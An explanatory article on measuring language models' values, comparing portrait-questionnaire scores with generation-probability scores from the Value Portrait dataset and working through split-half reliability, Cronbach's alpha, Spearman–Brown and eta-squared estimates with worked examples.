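# How reliable are questionnaire and generation-probability measures of language models' values?

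## What are the two ways of measuring a language model's values?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. People ask these chatbots how to stop overspending or whether to drop a friend who takes drugs, and the advice they get favours some goals over others. To find out which goals a model favours, researchers have taken most of their tools from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds and checks tests of personality, attitudes and abilities.

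Researchers measure a language model's values in two main ways. The first is to give the model a questionnaire written for people, which asks it about itself, and score its answers as a psychologist would. The second is to collect ready-made replies to everyday problems, each linked beforehand to a value such as benevolence or power, and calculate how likely the model is to generate each reply. Both methods produce a value profile, which is the model's scores on all the values measured, usually read as a ranking.

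*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) defines value measurement as a function that takes a list of values and data on what someone does and says, and returns a number for each value's relative importance. The definition does not involve feelings or inner experience, so "value" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Saying that a model "puts benevolence above power" describes its answers or the probabilities it assigns, whether or not the model has an inner life. Psychologists call the property that a test is meant to measure a "construct". They cannot observe constructs directly even in people, so they infer them from responses.

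### Schwartz's ten values

Studies of language models' values mostly take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) sets out ten basic values in four groups.

| Value | What it aims at | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action; choosing, creating, exploring | Openness to change |
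| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control or dominance over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
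| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is in frequent contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) gives power versus universalism and tradition versus hedonism as examples of conflicts that people face almost everywhere. Because of these conflicts, the theory is mainly about priorities. Most people will agree that safety, success and kindness are all good,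 but they differ in what they give up when they cannot have everything.

### From a portrait to a score

The Portrait Values Questionnaire comes in several lengths, and the 40-item version, PVQ-40, matters most here. It is an established questionnaire, meaning a test written and validated for people. An item is one scored unit of a test, and each PVQ-40 item describes an imaginary person in two sentences. The respondent says how similar that person is to him or her. Item 39, for example, begins "He always wants to be the one who makes the decisions" and adds that he likes to lead. Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire*, a software company's copy of the test, lists items 2, 17 and 39 under power, though the respondent never sees that word. Other values have three to six items.

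There are six possible answers, from "Not like me at all" (1) to "Very much like me" (6). Four of the six express some degree of similarity because, as Schwartz explains, people in pretests used the positive side more often and needed finer steps there. GESIS, a German social-science institute, documents the 21-item version with the numbers reversed, so that 1 means "Very much like me". This can mislead anyone comparing published scores.

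To give the questionnaire to a language model, researchers put each portrait in a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) replaced "he" or "she" in the portraits with "they" and instructed each model to return only one of the six phrases. Because the order of the options can affect a model's choice, they ran every item twice, once with the options from high to low and once from low to high, and averaged the two answers. If a model answers 1 to item 39 in one order and 2 in the other, the item scores 1.5. If items 2 and 17 also score 1.5, the model's power score is the average of the three, 1.50. Song and colleagues report a power score of 1.50 and a benevolence score of 5.62 for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

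For many purposes, the researcher then centres the scores by subtracting the respondent's mean over all items from each value score. Some respondents say "like me" to nearly everything and others to nearly nothing, and centring removes this habit from the scores. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave a 57-item version of the questionnaire to six models. They centred the scores because this is the recommended practice in value research and makes the scores comparable with those from human samples.

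Song and colleagues' scores show how much centring can matter. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, averages only 1.75 over the forty items, while Qwen 3 30B averages 5.31. On raw scores, Qwen 2.5 7B appears to value benevolence (2.12) less than Qwen 3 30B values power (3.17). Centring reverses the order, with benevolence in Qwen 2.5 7B at about +0.4 and power in Qwen 3 30B at about −2.1. For Qwen 2.5 72B, whose mean is 4.10, centring puts benevolence at about +1.5 and power at about −2.6.

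Centring subtracts the same number from all of a model's value scores, so it does not change their order. It also cannot add information that is missing from the answers. For example, Qwen 3 30B has the maximum score of 6.00 on five values, and they are still tied after centring. A manual for the 57-item version, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

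### From a reply to a log-probability

The second method uses the probabilities a language model computes when it produces text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. To write a reply, a chatbot picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A researcher can instead supply a finished reply and read off the probability the model assigned to each token in it.

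Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole reply. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01. For a reply of fifty tokens the product is very small, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. In natural logarithms the example becomes −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 = −4.61. A log-probability is zero or negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. The sum over all the tokens of a reply is its summed score, and dividing that by the number of tokens gives the per-token mean score. The choice between the two matters because each additional token can lower a summed score but never raise it.

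To measure values with log-probabilities, a researcher needs replies whose link to a value is already known. The Value Portrait dataset supplies such replies.

### How Value Portrait ties replies to values

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, began with about 1.1 million real messages from people. These came from two collections of chatbot conversations (ShareGPT and LMSYS), the Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, and the American advice column Dear Abby. Automatic filters and a manual review reduced them to 104 queries, 26 from each source. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote five different replies to each query, making 520 query-reply pairs. Han and colleagues had first tried to have each reply written for a particular value, but only 11.25% of those replies matched the intended value, so they asked for a range of viewpoints instead.

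Annotators would usually then read each reply and name the value it expresses. Han and colleagues distrusted this method, so they tested 20 items from each of two older datasets labeled this way. They asked people to what extent they would say or do the same as in each item, then compared the answers with those people's own questionnaire scores. The comparison supported the original label for only one item in the first dataset and two in the second. The samples are small, but the results are poor enough to justify their distrust.

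Their alternative links a reply to values based on who agrees with it, regardless of what it seems to be about. They recruited 681 people, and about 46 of them rated each pair on the question "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?", using the PVQ's six answer options. The raters also filled in the 21-item questionnaire. For every reply and every value, Han and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the reply's ratings and the raters' scores on that value. A reply counts as an item for a value when this correlation reaches .30 and is statistically significant (p < .05).

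One ShareGPT query comes from a person who spends money on impulse when bored and wants other ways to deal with the boredom. One of the five replies suggests free adventures, such as exploring the city or geocaching, for the thrill of it. This reply is tagged only with hedonism, because its correlation with hedonism is +.345 and its correlation with stimulation is +.275, just short of the threshold. A reader would probably have labeled it stimulation. It gets no tag for security because that correlation is negative (−.335), which means that people who prize security tended to reject the reply.

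Song and colleagues count 286 value tags in the dataset, spread over 221 of the 520 replies. The tags are unevenly distributed, with 64 tagged replies for power and only 11 for self-direction.

A single tag is not very reliable, because there were only 46 raters. If no reply had any real connection with any value, the same rule would still pass more than 200 of the 5,200 combinations of a reply and a value by chance, counting both positive and negative correlations. Han and colleagues found 549. Some tags look strange. For example, a reply to "What is love?" that describes love as connection and constant nurturing correlates at +.326 with power and at −.310 with benevolence. This could be a real pattern in who likes such sentences, or it could be noise.

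The tags are informative as a set, however. Song and colleagues estimated the links between replies and values on four fifths of the raters and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating until every rater had been in the test group. Raters in the test group gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles (p = .001). Averages over many tagged replies are therefore more trustworthy than any single reply.

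### From log-probabilities to a value score

Value Portrait can be used with or without log-probabilities. Han and colleagues used it as a kind of questionnaire, asking 44 models how similar each reply to a query was to their own thoughts. Song and colleagues instead prompted models with only the query and an instruction to respond naturally, then calculated the summed log-probability of each of the same five replies as a continuation. This method scores each reply separately and does not require the model to assess itself. Song and colleagues chose fixed replies over free answers because free answers would have to be labelled with values, and such labels contain many errors.

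A generation-probability score is a value score computed from log-probabilities in this way. For a value *c*, Song and colleagues calculate it in two steps:

$$m_q = \frac{L_{q,1} + L_{q,2} + \dots + L_{q,k}}{k}, \qquad \text{score}(c) = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_N}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of scenarios (the queries) with at least one reply tagged *c*, *k* is the number of replies with that tag in scenario *q*, and each *L* is the summed score of one of those replies. The formula averages the scores within each scenario and then averages the results across scenarios, so each scenario has the same weight however many of its replies carry the tag. Suppose one scenario has two replies tagged power, with summed scores of −150 and −170, and another has one, with a score of −200. The first scenario averages −160 and the second −200, so the power score is −180. A plain average over the three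 replies would be −173, because the first scenario would count twice.

For Qwen 2.5 72B, the results range from −161.8 for benevolence, the highest of the ten values, down to −198.2 for power and −204.9 for hedonism. These numbers are hard to read as strengths of preference. The gap of 36 between benevolence and power means that the typical probabilities of the replies differ by a factor of several quadrillion, which is implausibly large as a measure of how much more the model prefers benevolence. The sum also depends on the replies' wording and length, as well as the values they appeal to. Song and colleagues therefore use only the order of the ten values when they compare these profiles with questionnaire profiles.

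### Two uses of a score, and two ways to fail

We can use that order to check whether a model puts benevolence above power, for example. Finding which of several models puts the most weight on benevolence is a different task, and a score that ranks values well within one model may be useless for it.

Song and colleagues state that absolute generation-probability scores are not comparable across models, but that the order of the scores within each model is meaningful. All ten scores of Google's Gemma 3 27B lie between −300 and −266, while all ten of Qwen 3 235B's lie between −151 and −123. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that Gemma holds all ten values less strongly than Qwen does, which makes no sense for a measure of priorities. Models divide text into tokens differently and spread their probability more or less widely, which shifts all of a model's scores together.

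Questionnaire scores share a common scale, and centring removes a general tendency to agree, but the second use still requires more care than the first. A model whose answers are all close together, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, will have a centred benevolence score near zero even if benevolence ranks near the top of its profile.

For either use, researchers have to ask whether the score is reliable and valid. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. A score can be highly reliable without being valid. If an employer ranked job applicants' honesty by their height, two assistants with tape measures would produce almost the same ranking, but it would not measure honesty at all. A score that is mostly error, however, cannot be a good measure of anything. Researchers therefore usually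 check reliability first, for instance with a split-half test, which compares the scores from two halves of the same test. A good result does not show that the score is valid.

### Who can apply the second method

Anyone who can send a model a prompt can give it a questionnaire. The generation-probability method requires the log-probability of every token in a text that the researcher, not the model, has written. These are easy to obtain from open models, which anyone can download and run, and all eight models that Song and colleagues tested are open. A closed model's developer can also obtain them, but outside evaluators can do so only if the company's interface provides them. Otherwise, outside evaluators must rely on what the model writes, either in answer to a questionnaire or in free text. Ye and colleagues use free text. They have a second model extract value-laden statements from it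 and a third, which they trained for the task, rate which values the statements support or oppose.

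## What does a split-half test show about a language model?

A value score depends on the particular items in the test. The PVQ-40 measures power with three portraits, and three other portraits of power-seeking people might give the same model a different score. Writing a second questionnaire and comparing the results would check this directly. A split-half test takes less work because it treats the two halves of an existing test as two short tests of the same thing.

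### From two halves to one coefficient

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the items for each value into two halves.
2. Score each half as if it were the whole test.
3. Correlate the two sets of scores. The correlation, *r*, is 1 when the two sets rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.
4. Correct *r* for the fact that each half has only half the items.

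The correction is necessary because chance errors partly cancel when a researcher averages over items, so a short test contains more error than a long one. The usual formula for it is the Spearman–Brown correction:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A half-test correlation of .50 becomes 1.00/1.50, or .67.

The formula follows from a simple model in which each half-test score is the sum of a true part with variance *T* and an error with variance *E*, and the errors in the two halves are independent. The halves share only the true part, so their correlation is *r* = *T*/(*T* + *E*). Adding the halves doubles the true part, which multiplies its variance by four. Because the errors are independent, their variances add up to 2*E*. The true part therefore accounts for 4*T*/(4*T* + 2*E*) of the variance in the full test, which simplifies to 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

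The same reasoning predicts the reliability of a test *t* times as long as one whose reliability is *r*:

$$\text{reliability}_t = \frac{t\,r}{1+(t-1)\,r}$$

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, gives the example of a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of .80, which would rise to .89 with 100 items of the same kind and to .94 with 200. In the chapter's simulated benchmark, a single graded answer has a reliability of only about .09, but by the formula a hundred such answers together reach .91. A high coefficient may therefore come from a few good items or from many poor ones.

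### Cronbach's alpha and the luck of the split

Many studies report Cronbach's alpha instead of a split-half coefficient. For a test of *N* items,

$$\alpha = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(1-\frac{\text{sum of the item variances}}{\text{variance of the total score}}\right)$$

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. The more the items rise and fall together, the more the total varies, and the closer alpha comes to 1. Stanford AIMS Lab describes alpha as the average over all possible splits of the test. It also warns that alpha is too low when some items reflect the construct much more strongly than others, and recommends using a related coefficient, McDonald's omega, in that case.

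The link with alpha explains why one split is a poor basis for a conclusion. Researchers often put the odd-numbered items in one half and the even-numbered items in the other, but this is only one of 126 ways to divide ten items into two equal halves. If the test alternates between two topics, or between positive and negative statements, the odd–even halves will differ systematically. If it places near-duplicates next to each other, the odd–even split puts one of each pair in each half, and the correlation comes out too high. A researcher can avoid both problems by splitting the items at random many times, for instance 1,000, and reporting the average coefficient and its spread. The result then doesn't depend on one arbitrary split, though repeated splitting can't make up for a lack of items.

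When a test measures ten values, its items must be randomly divided within each value, or one half could end up without any power items. The PVQ-40 has three power items, which can't be split equally, so the half that receives the extra item should vary from split to split.

### Replies to the same scenario belong in the same half

Any two of the five replies to a Value Portrait query share a topic and much of their vocabulary. A model may therefore assign both a high probability, or both a low one, for reasons unrelated to values. If one reply goes into each half, the halves will agree partly because they cover the same scenarios.

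The effect can be large. Suppose a power score comes from ten scenarios with two power replies each, and a researcher wants to know how well it ranks a group of models. Let the models' true differences in power have a variance of 1. Each scenario adds its own quirks with a variance of 4, and each reply adds further quirks, also with a variance of 4. There are two ways to split the twenty replies:

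| | Whole scenarios together | One reply per scenario in each half |
|---|---|---|
| Content of each half | 5 scenarios, 2 replies each | 10 scenarios, 1 reply each |
| Variance of a half-test score | 1 + 4/5 + 4/10 = 2.2 | 1 + 4/10 + 4/10 = 1.8 |
| Variance common to both halves | 1 | 1 + 4/10 = 1.4 |
| Correlation of the halves | .45 | .78 |
| After Spearman–Brown | .63 | .88 |

For estimating how well the score would hold up with ten new scenarios, the correct figure is .63. The other split counts the quirks of the ten scenarios as part of the construct. These numbers are invented, and the other split can also make reliability look too low. Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the five replies to each query distinct and polarizing, so a model that rates one reply highly may rate another low for that reason. In both cases the replies are not independent, so it is safer to split the test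 by scenario. The generation-probability formula also treats the scenario as its unit.

Replies with more than one tag raise a similar problem, because they count toward more than one value score. Each of these replies should go into the same half for all of its values.

### Values, models or runs

Researchers use "split-half" for calculations that have little in common except that each splits something in half. The coefficient's meaning depends on what the researchers correlate.

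| What the researcher correlates | Pairs of scores | What a high coefficient shows |
|---|---|---|
| One model's ten value scores from half A of the items with its ten scores from half B | Ten | Other items of the same kind would put this model's values in a similar order |
| Many models' scores on one value from half A with their scores from half B | One per model | Other items of the same kind would put these models in a similar order on this value |
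| Many models' scores from some runs with their scores from other runs, on the same items | One per model | The same items would produce similar scores if someone asked them again |

A high coefficient of one type does not imply a high coefficient of another. Suppose twenty models all score about 5 on benevolence and about 2 on power. Any two halves of the test will give each model a similar profile, so the correlation over values is close to 1. The correlation over models on benevolence alone may still be near 0, because the models differ so little that most of the variation in their scores is error.

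Some models choose much higher options than others whatever the item is about, as the PVQ-40 scores of the Qwen models showed. In a group of models that differ in this way, the uncentred scores from any two sets of items will correlate strongly across models, even if the order of the ten values within each model is pure noise.

Coefficients over ten values are also imprecise. By the standard formula, a correlation of .50 between ten pairs of scores has a 95% confidence interval from about −.19 to .86. With 25 pairs, the interval is still wide, from .13 to .75. A single model's split-half coefficient is therefore a rough estimate, and averaging over a thousand random splits does not help, because there are still only ten values.

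### Why repeated runs say so little about items

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt nearly always produces the same answer. If a researcher runs a questionnaire twice at temperature 0, the correlation between the two runs will be close to 1 whether the items are good, bad or nonsense. That correlation doesn't show what results other items would have given.

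For this reason, Stanford AIMS Lab specifies a temperature above 0 for test–retest coefficients that come from re-running a model. It also notes that models give different answers under different prompt formats even at temperature 0. Answers that match perfectly across two identical runs may still change a lot when someone rewords the instructions.

At a temperature above 0, repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary because of sampling, but not how much its score depends on the choice of items. Averaging over enough runs removes the sampling noise and leaves the model's expected answer to each item. If the model's interface provides log-probabilities, a researcher can calculate this expected answer directly by multiplying each option's number by its probability and adding the results. Generation-probability scores involve no sampling, so recalculating them on the same model gives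 the same log-probabilities apart from small numerical differences, and this stability is not evidence that the scores are reliable.

### The coefficients of an instrument written for language models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reports both item-based and run-based coefficients, so the two can be compared. The instrument's items cover chatbot habits, such as refusing requests or adding unrequested detail, instead of Schwartz's values. Contreras gave 240 direct statements to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each at temperature 1.0, with a fresh conversation for every answer. After a factor analysis, which groups items that rise and fall together across respondents, Contreras settled on five traits and kept 100 of the statements.

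| Trait | Items | Alpha | Split-half (odd–even) | Cross-run correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | .972 | .979 | .991 |
| Deference | 26 | .974 | .995 | .965 |
| Guardedness | 16 | .936 | .977 | .975 |
| Boldness | 10 | .930 | .927 | .992 |
| Verbosity | 19 | .940 | .953 | .994 |

Alpha and the odd–even coefficient are calculated from the 25 models' mean answers to each item. They show that one half of the guardedness items, for instance, would rank these models in much the same order as the other half. The cross-run correlation compares scores from runs 1–15 with scores from runs 16–30 on identical items. Each boldness score in that comparison averages 150 answers and each responsiveness score averages 435, so little sampling noise remains. For the seven models with available log-probabilities, the 30-run averages had a mean correlation of .999 with the directly calculated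 expected answers.

The table also shows that a single split can be misleading. For deference, alpha implies that 2.6% of the variance is error, while the odd–even split implies 0.5%. Answers to the odd and even items come from separate conversations, so both sampling noise and differences between items should lower the odd–even coefficient. Only sampling noise lowers the cross-run correlation, which is .965, or .982 after the Spearman–Brown correction for the full 30 runs. The odd–even coefficient should therefore be no higher than .982, so its value of .995 is probably due to chance. Alpha, at .974, still supports the conclusion that the scale is highly consistent.

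A more serious concern is that Contreras chose the items partly because they correlated with each other in these models, which raises alpha. Contreras selected the items using runs 1–15 and then recalculated the coefficients on runs 16–30, where alpha was .931 to .972 and the split-half coefficients were .927 to .994. This check is weaker than it appears because both sets of runs come from the same 25 models, and the cross-run correlations show that their scores hardly changed. Items that correlated by chance in those models would do so again in runs 16–30. Contreras also repeated the factor analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer's models each time, and at least 90 of the 100 items stayed with their original trait. That is better evidence, although a new set of models would be a stronger test.

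The coefficients also apply only to items in the same format. Contreras wrote another 60 items on the same twelve topics as the direct statements, each describing a situation and offering four responses. Across the 25 models, scores from the two formats had a mean correlation of −.067. Splitting the direct statements in half cannot detect this, because both halves have the same format.

Contreras's paper uses "split-half" in two more ways. One compares the factor analyses from the two sets of runs to see whether the same items group together, and gives similarities of .957 to .976. The other divides human ratings of the models' replies at random and gives .31 to .62. Without further detail, "the split-half reliability" of the study could therefore mean anything from .31 to .995.

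### The coefficients of Value Portrait

Han and colleagues report an alpha for each of the ten values in Value Portrait, used as a questionnaire. They ran the models at temperature 0 and averaged the ratings over six prompts. Alpha is highest for power (.96), achievement (.95), stimulation (.93) and hedonism (.92). It is .87 to .89 for benevolence, universalism, conformity, self-direction and security, and lowest for tradition (.76). They calculated alpha across models, so it measures how consistently the replies to different items for the same value rank the models. Using temperature 0 is not a problem here, because alpha compares different items rather than repeated runs.

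The ranking partly reflects scale length, since power has 64 tagged replies and self-direction only 11. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for a single reply gives a reliability of about .27 for power and .38 for self-direction. With only 11 replies, power would have an alpha of about .80, below self-direction's .87. The individual self-direction replies are therefore more consistent than the power replies, even though the power scale has the higher coefficient.

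Han and colleagues mention centring for the value scores but not for the alpha calculation. If the ratings used for alpha were not centred, each model's general tendency to choose high or low options would have raised alpha for all ten values. The average over possible splits also includes splits that put replies to the same query in different halves. The figures are good evidence that the ratings are not random, but they do not estimate how reliably Value Portrait ranks the ten values within one model. They also do not apply to generation-probability scores, which come from different data.

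### How unreliable scores hide agreement

Reliability matters for any comparison between two measures, because error makes them look less alike than they are. Random errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other, so they leave the covariance between the measures unchanged. They do increase the spread of each measure. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it shrinks:

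$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Measurement error lowers the correlation between two methods, an effect psychologists call attenuation. If two methods agree perfectly apart from error and have reliabilities of .70 and .50, the expected correlation between them is √.35, or .59. A researcher who expected a figure near 1 might wrongly conclude that the methods measure different things.

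The square root of a measure's reliability is a ceiling on the correlation it can be expected to reach with another measure. Contreras used this ceiling to judge how well the questionnaire scores could match human ratings of the same models' replies. The reliability of the ratings, estimated from 1,000 random splits for each trait, ranged from .31 to .62, so the ceiling was between .55 and .78. Most of the correlations Contreras found were close to zero, which is too low for unreliable ratings alone to explain.

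Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation. When the reliabilities are low, the correction is large, and a small error in either reliability changes the estimate a great deal. If both reliabilities are .30, an observed correlation of .30 becomes 1.00. The formula also assumes that the two measures' errors are unrelated. If the same flaw affects both measures, the observed correlation can be too high instead of too low.

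Correcting a correlation for unreliability requires reliabilities that describe the same kind of variation as the correlation. To compare one model's ten-value questionnaire profile with its generation-probability profile, a researcher needs to know how reliably each method orders the ten values within that model. Alphas calculated across models don't measure this, and cross-run correlations are even less suitable because they don't account for the choice of items at all.

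### Reliability from eta-squared

A researcher can estimate the reliability of a profile within one model without splitting anything. The estimate starts from eta-squared (η²), the share of the variance among item scores that the value labels explain. If items for the same value had identical scores and different values had different scores, η² would be 1. Its size is hard to interpret on its own because even random labels would explain some of the variance by chance. For 40 items and ten values, the expected η² under random labelling is 9/39, or .23.

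The first step is to convert η² into an *F* ratio, which compares the variation between values with the variation among items of the same value. With *K* values and *N* items,

$$F = \frac{\eta^2/(K-1)}{(1-\eta^2)/(N-K)}$$

To get from *F* to reliability, let *V* be the variance of the true value means, *E* the error variance of a single item and *n* the number of items per value. Averaging *n* items reduces the error variance to *E*/*n*, so the reliability of a value mean is *V*/(*V* + *E*/*n*). Stanford AIMS Lab works out the expected sizes of such variance terms for a set of models that all answer the same items. The algebra has the same form when values take the place of models and each value has its own items. The top of the *F* ratio is then *E* + *nV* on average, and the bottom is *E*. Therefore

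$$1-\frac{1}{F} \approx 1-\frac{E}{E+nV} = \frac{nV}{E+nV} = \frac{V}{V+E/n}$$

which is the reliability of the value means. When *F* is below 1, the formula gives a negative number, and the estimate is set to zero because reliability can't be negative.

For the PVQ-40, *K* is 10 and *N* is 40. With an η² of .526, *F* is (.526/9)/(.474/30), or 3.70, and the reliability is 1 − 1/3.70, or about .73. This figure is a calculation from the formula, and nobody obtained it by actually splitting the test. Other values of η² give the following results for a test of the same size:

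| η² | *F* | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| .15 | 0.59 | 0 (floored) |
| .23 | 1.00 | 0 |
| .30 | 1.43 | .30 |
| .40 | 2.22 | .55 |
| .526 | 3.70 | .73 |
| .70 | 7.78 | .87 |

The same η² means a much higher reliability on a longer test. With 300 items and ten values, an η² of .10 would give a reliability of about .72, nearly the same as an η² of .526 gives on the PVQ-40. It is therefore misleading to compare the η² of a short questionnaire directly with that of a long list of replies, such as the one behind the generation-probability scores.

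A reliability of .73 is respectable for a whole profile but leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual values. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a score, is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability), which here is about half the standard deviation of the ten value scores. Two values need to be about 1.4 standard deviations apart before the difference between them is clearly larger than error. The top and bottom values in a profile will often be that far apart, but values ranked next to each other usually won't. If the .73 estimate comes from a single model, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly .3 to .9, assuming normally distributed errors.

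The conversion assumes that each value has a similar number of items. The PVQ-40 has three to six items per value, which is close enough for a rough average, but the same calculation gives about .67 for a value with three items and .80 for one with six. Value Portrait's item counts are far more uneven, so a single figure for all ten values hides much larger differences.

The conversion also assumes that items are independent, meaning that items for the same value agree only because of that value. Several replies to one scenario can break this assumption, and so can similar wording. If the portraits for power are worded similarly, a model may answer them alike for that reason alone, which raises η², *F* and the estimated reliability.

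## Why do questionnaire items agree with each other?

Language models tend to give similar answers to questionnaire items that measure the same value. On the PVQ-40, Song and colleagues found an average η² of .526 for eight models, compared with about .23 for random value labels. They also used the Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), a personality test that measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism with 44 short statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The average η² on the BFI-44 was .492, compared with about .09 for random labels.

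Psychologists would take such figures from human respondents as a sign that the items measure something real about the person. Several other explanations are possible for a language model, and they do not all concern the same statistic. η² describes one model's answers, while alpha describes differences between models, so something that raises alpha may leave η² unchanged or lower it.

### Four explanations and their predictions

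Items may agree because the model has a stable disposition, meaning a tendency that shows up in many situations. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2023) assume in *AI Psychometrics* that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the personalities and values of the people who wrote their training text. Items about power would then get similar scores because the model really favours or disfavours power.

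Items may also agree because they are transparent, meaning that their wording makes the construct they measure easy to recognise. If a portrait is obviously about power, a model can give the answer that suits a helpful assistant, and do the same for every other power item. Its answers will then agree with each other, whatever advice it gives to users.

A third possible explanation is memorization. Well-known questionnaires are online, along with their scoring keys and many discussions of typical results, so models may have been trained on all of these. Finally, a model may tend to choose high or low options regardless of what the item is about.

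Reverse-worded items, which describe the opposite of the trait, help distinguish these explanations. For example, agreeing with "is reserved" lowers the extraversion score, so researchers reverse-score the answer before averaging it with the others.

| Explanation | If the wording hides the construct | If half the items are reverse-worded | If the items are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable disposition | Items still agree, perhaps less closely | Items agree after recoding | Items agree |
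| Recognition | Agreement weakens | Items agree after recoding | Items agree if they are transparent |
| Memory of the test | Agreement weakens | Items agree if the model remembers the key | Agreement disappears |
| Habit of using one end of the scale | No change | Items contradict each other after recoding | No change |

A model's answers would be orderly and repeatable under any of the four explanations, so showing that they aren't random is not enough to tell the explanations apart. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) concludes that models have coherent and relatively stable profiles "rather than random behavior patterns", but concedes that the profiles may reflect common patterns in language. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated tests gave stable information about which model was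 answering, though less so when the language of the test changed. Both findings fit a disposition, recognition or a fixed answer habit equally well.

### Can models tell what an item measures?

Song and colleagues showed seven models one item at a time, with the definition of one value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the yes/no answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of matching items that the model finds).

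$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a model answers "yes" to six PVQ-40 items when asked about power, including all three power items, its precision is .50 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of .67 out of a possible 1.

Averaged over constructs and models, F1 was .69 for the PVQ-40, .72 for the 21-item version, .83 for the BFI-44 and .80 for its ten-item version, but only .09 for the scenarios and replies of Value Portrait. A model that always said "yes" would get about .18 on the PVQ-40, .33 on the BFI-44 and .12 on Value Portrait. The models therefore did far better than this baseline on the questionnaires, but no better on Value Portrait.

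The cues are in the wording of the items. Song and colleagues also used a sentence encoder, a small program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They matched each questionnaire item to the construct definition with the most similar numbers, and the match was correct for 77–81% of the items. For Value Portrait replies, it was correct for 11% of the values and 26% of the traits, where guessing would give 10% and 20%.

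The low figures for Value Portrait, however, could mean either that the values in the replies are hard to detect or that the tags describe the replies poorly. For example, the reply about free adventures is tagged for hedonism but not stimulation, so a model that sensibly answers "stimulation" is marked wrong. The question was also slightly stricter for Value Portrait, since it asked whether the item "primarily" measured the construct. The gap between .83 and .09 is therefore probably larger than the real difference in transparency, but this does not affect the finding that models can easily recognize what the questionnaires measure.

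Recognising a construct does not guarantee consistent answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had the best recognition score on the BFI-44 (.98) but the lowest η² (.146), which is indistinguishable from chance. Gemma 3 4B had the worst recognition score (.67) and the highest η² (.787). Across the seven models, the correlation between recognition and η² is about −.7 for the BFI-44 and about 0 for the PVQ-40. Seven models are too few for a firm estimate, but these figures don't support the idea that better recognition produces more consistency. Consistency must also depend on what a model does with the information.

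### What happens when the items hide their constructs?

Rewording the items gives better evidence than comparing models, because the model stays the same. Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and the BFI-44 to describe concrete behaviour instead of naming the construct. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Item 39 of the PVQ-40, about always wanting to make the decisions, became a description of someone who names a restaurant when the group can't settle on one and usually ends up running the committees they join.

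The new wording made the constructs harder to recognise. With all eight models included, mean F1 fell from .85 to .68 on the BFI-44 but only from .70 to .63 on the PVQ-40. The sentence encoder's accuracy fell from 77% to 48% on the BFI-44 and from 78% to 43% on the PVQ-40.

On the BFI-44, η² fell in all eight models, and the average dropped from .492 to .241. Song and colleagues tested this drop by flipping the signs of the eight changes in all 256 possible ways. Only the actual set of signs gave so large an average drop, so *p* is 1/256, or .004. On the PVQ-40, average η² fell from .526 to .432. Five models became less consistent and three became more consistent, including Qwen 3 30B, whose η² rose from .339 to .506. The *p*-value is .078, above the usual threshold of .05, so the PVQ-40 result is only suggestive.

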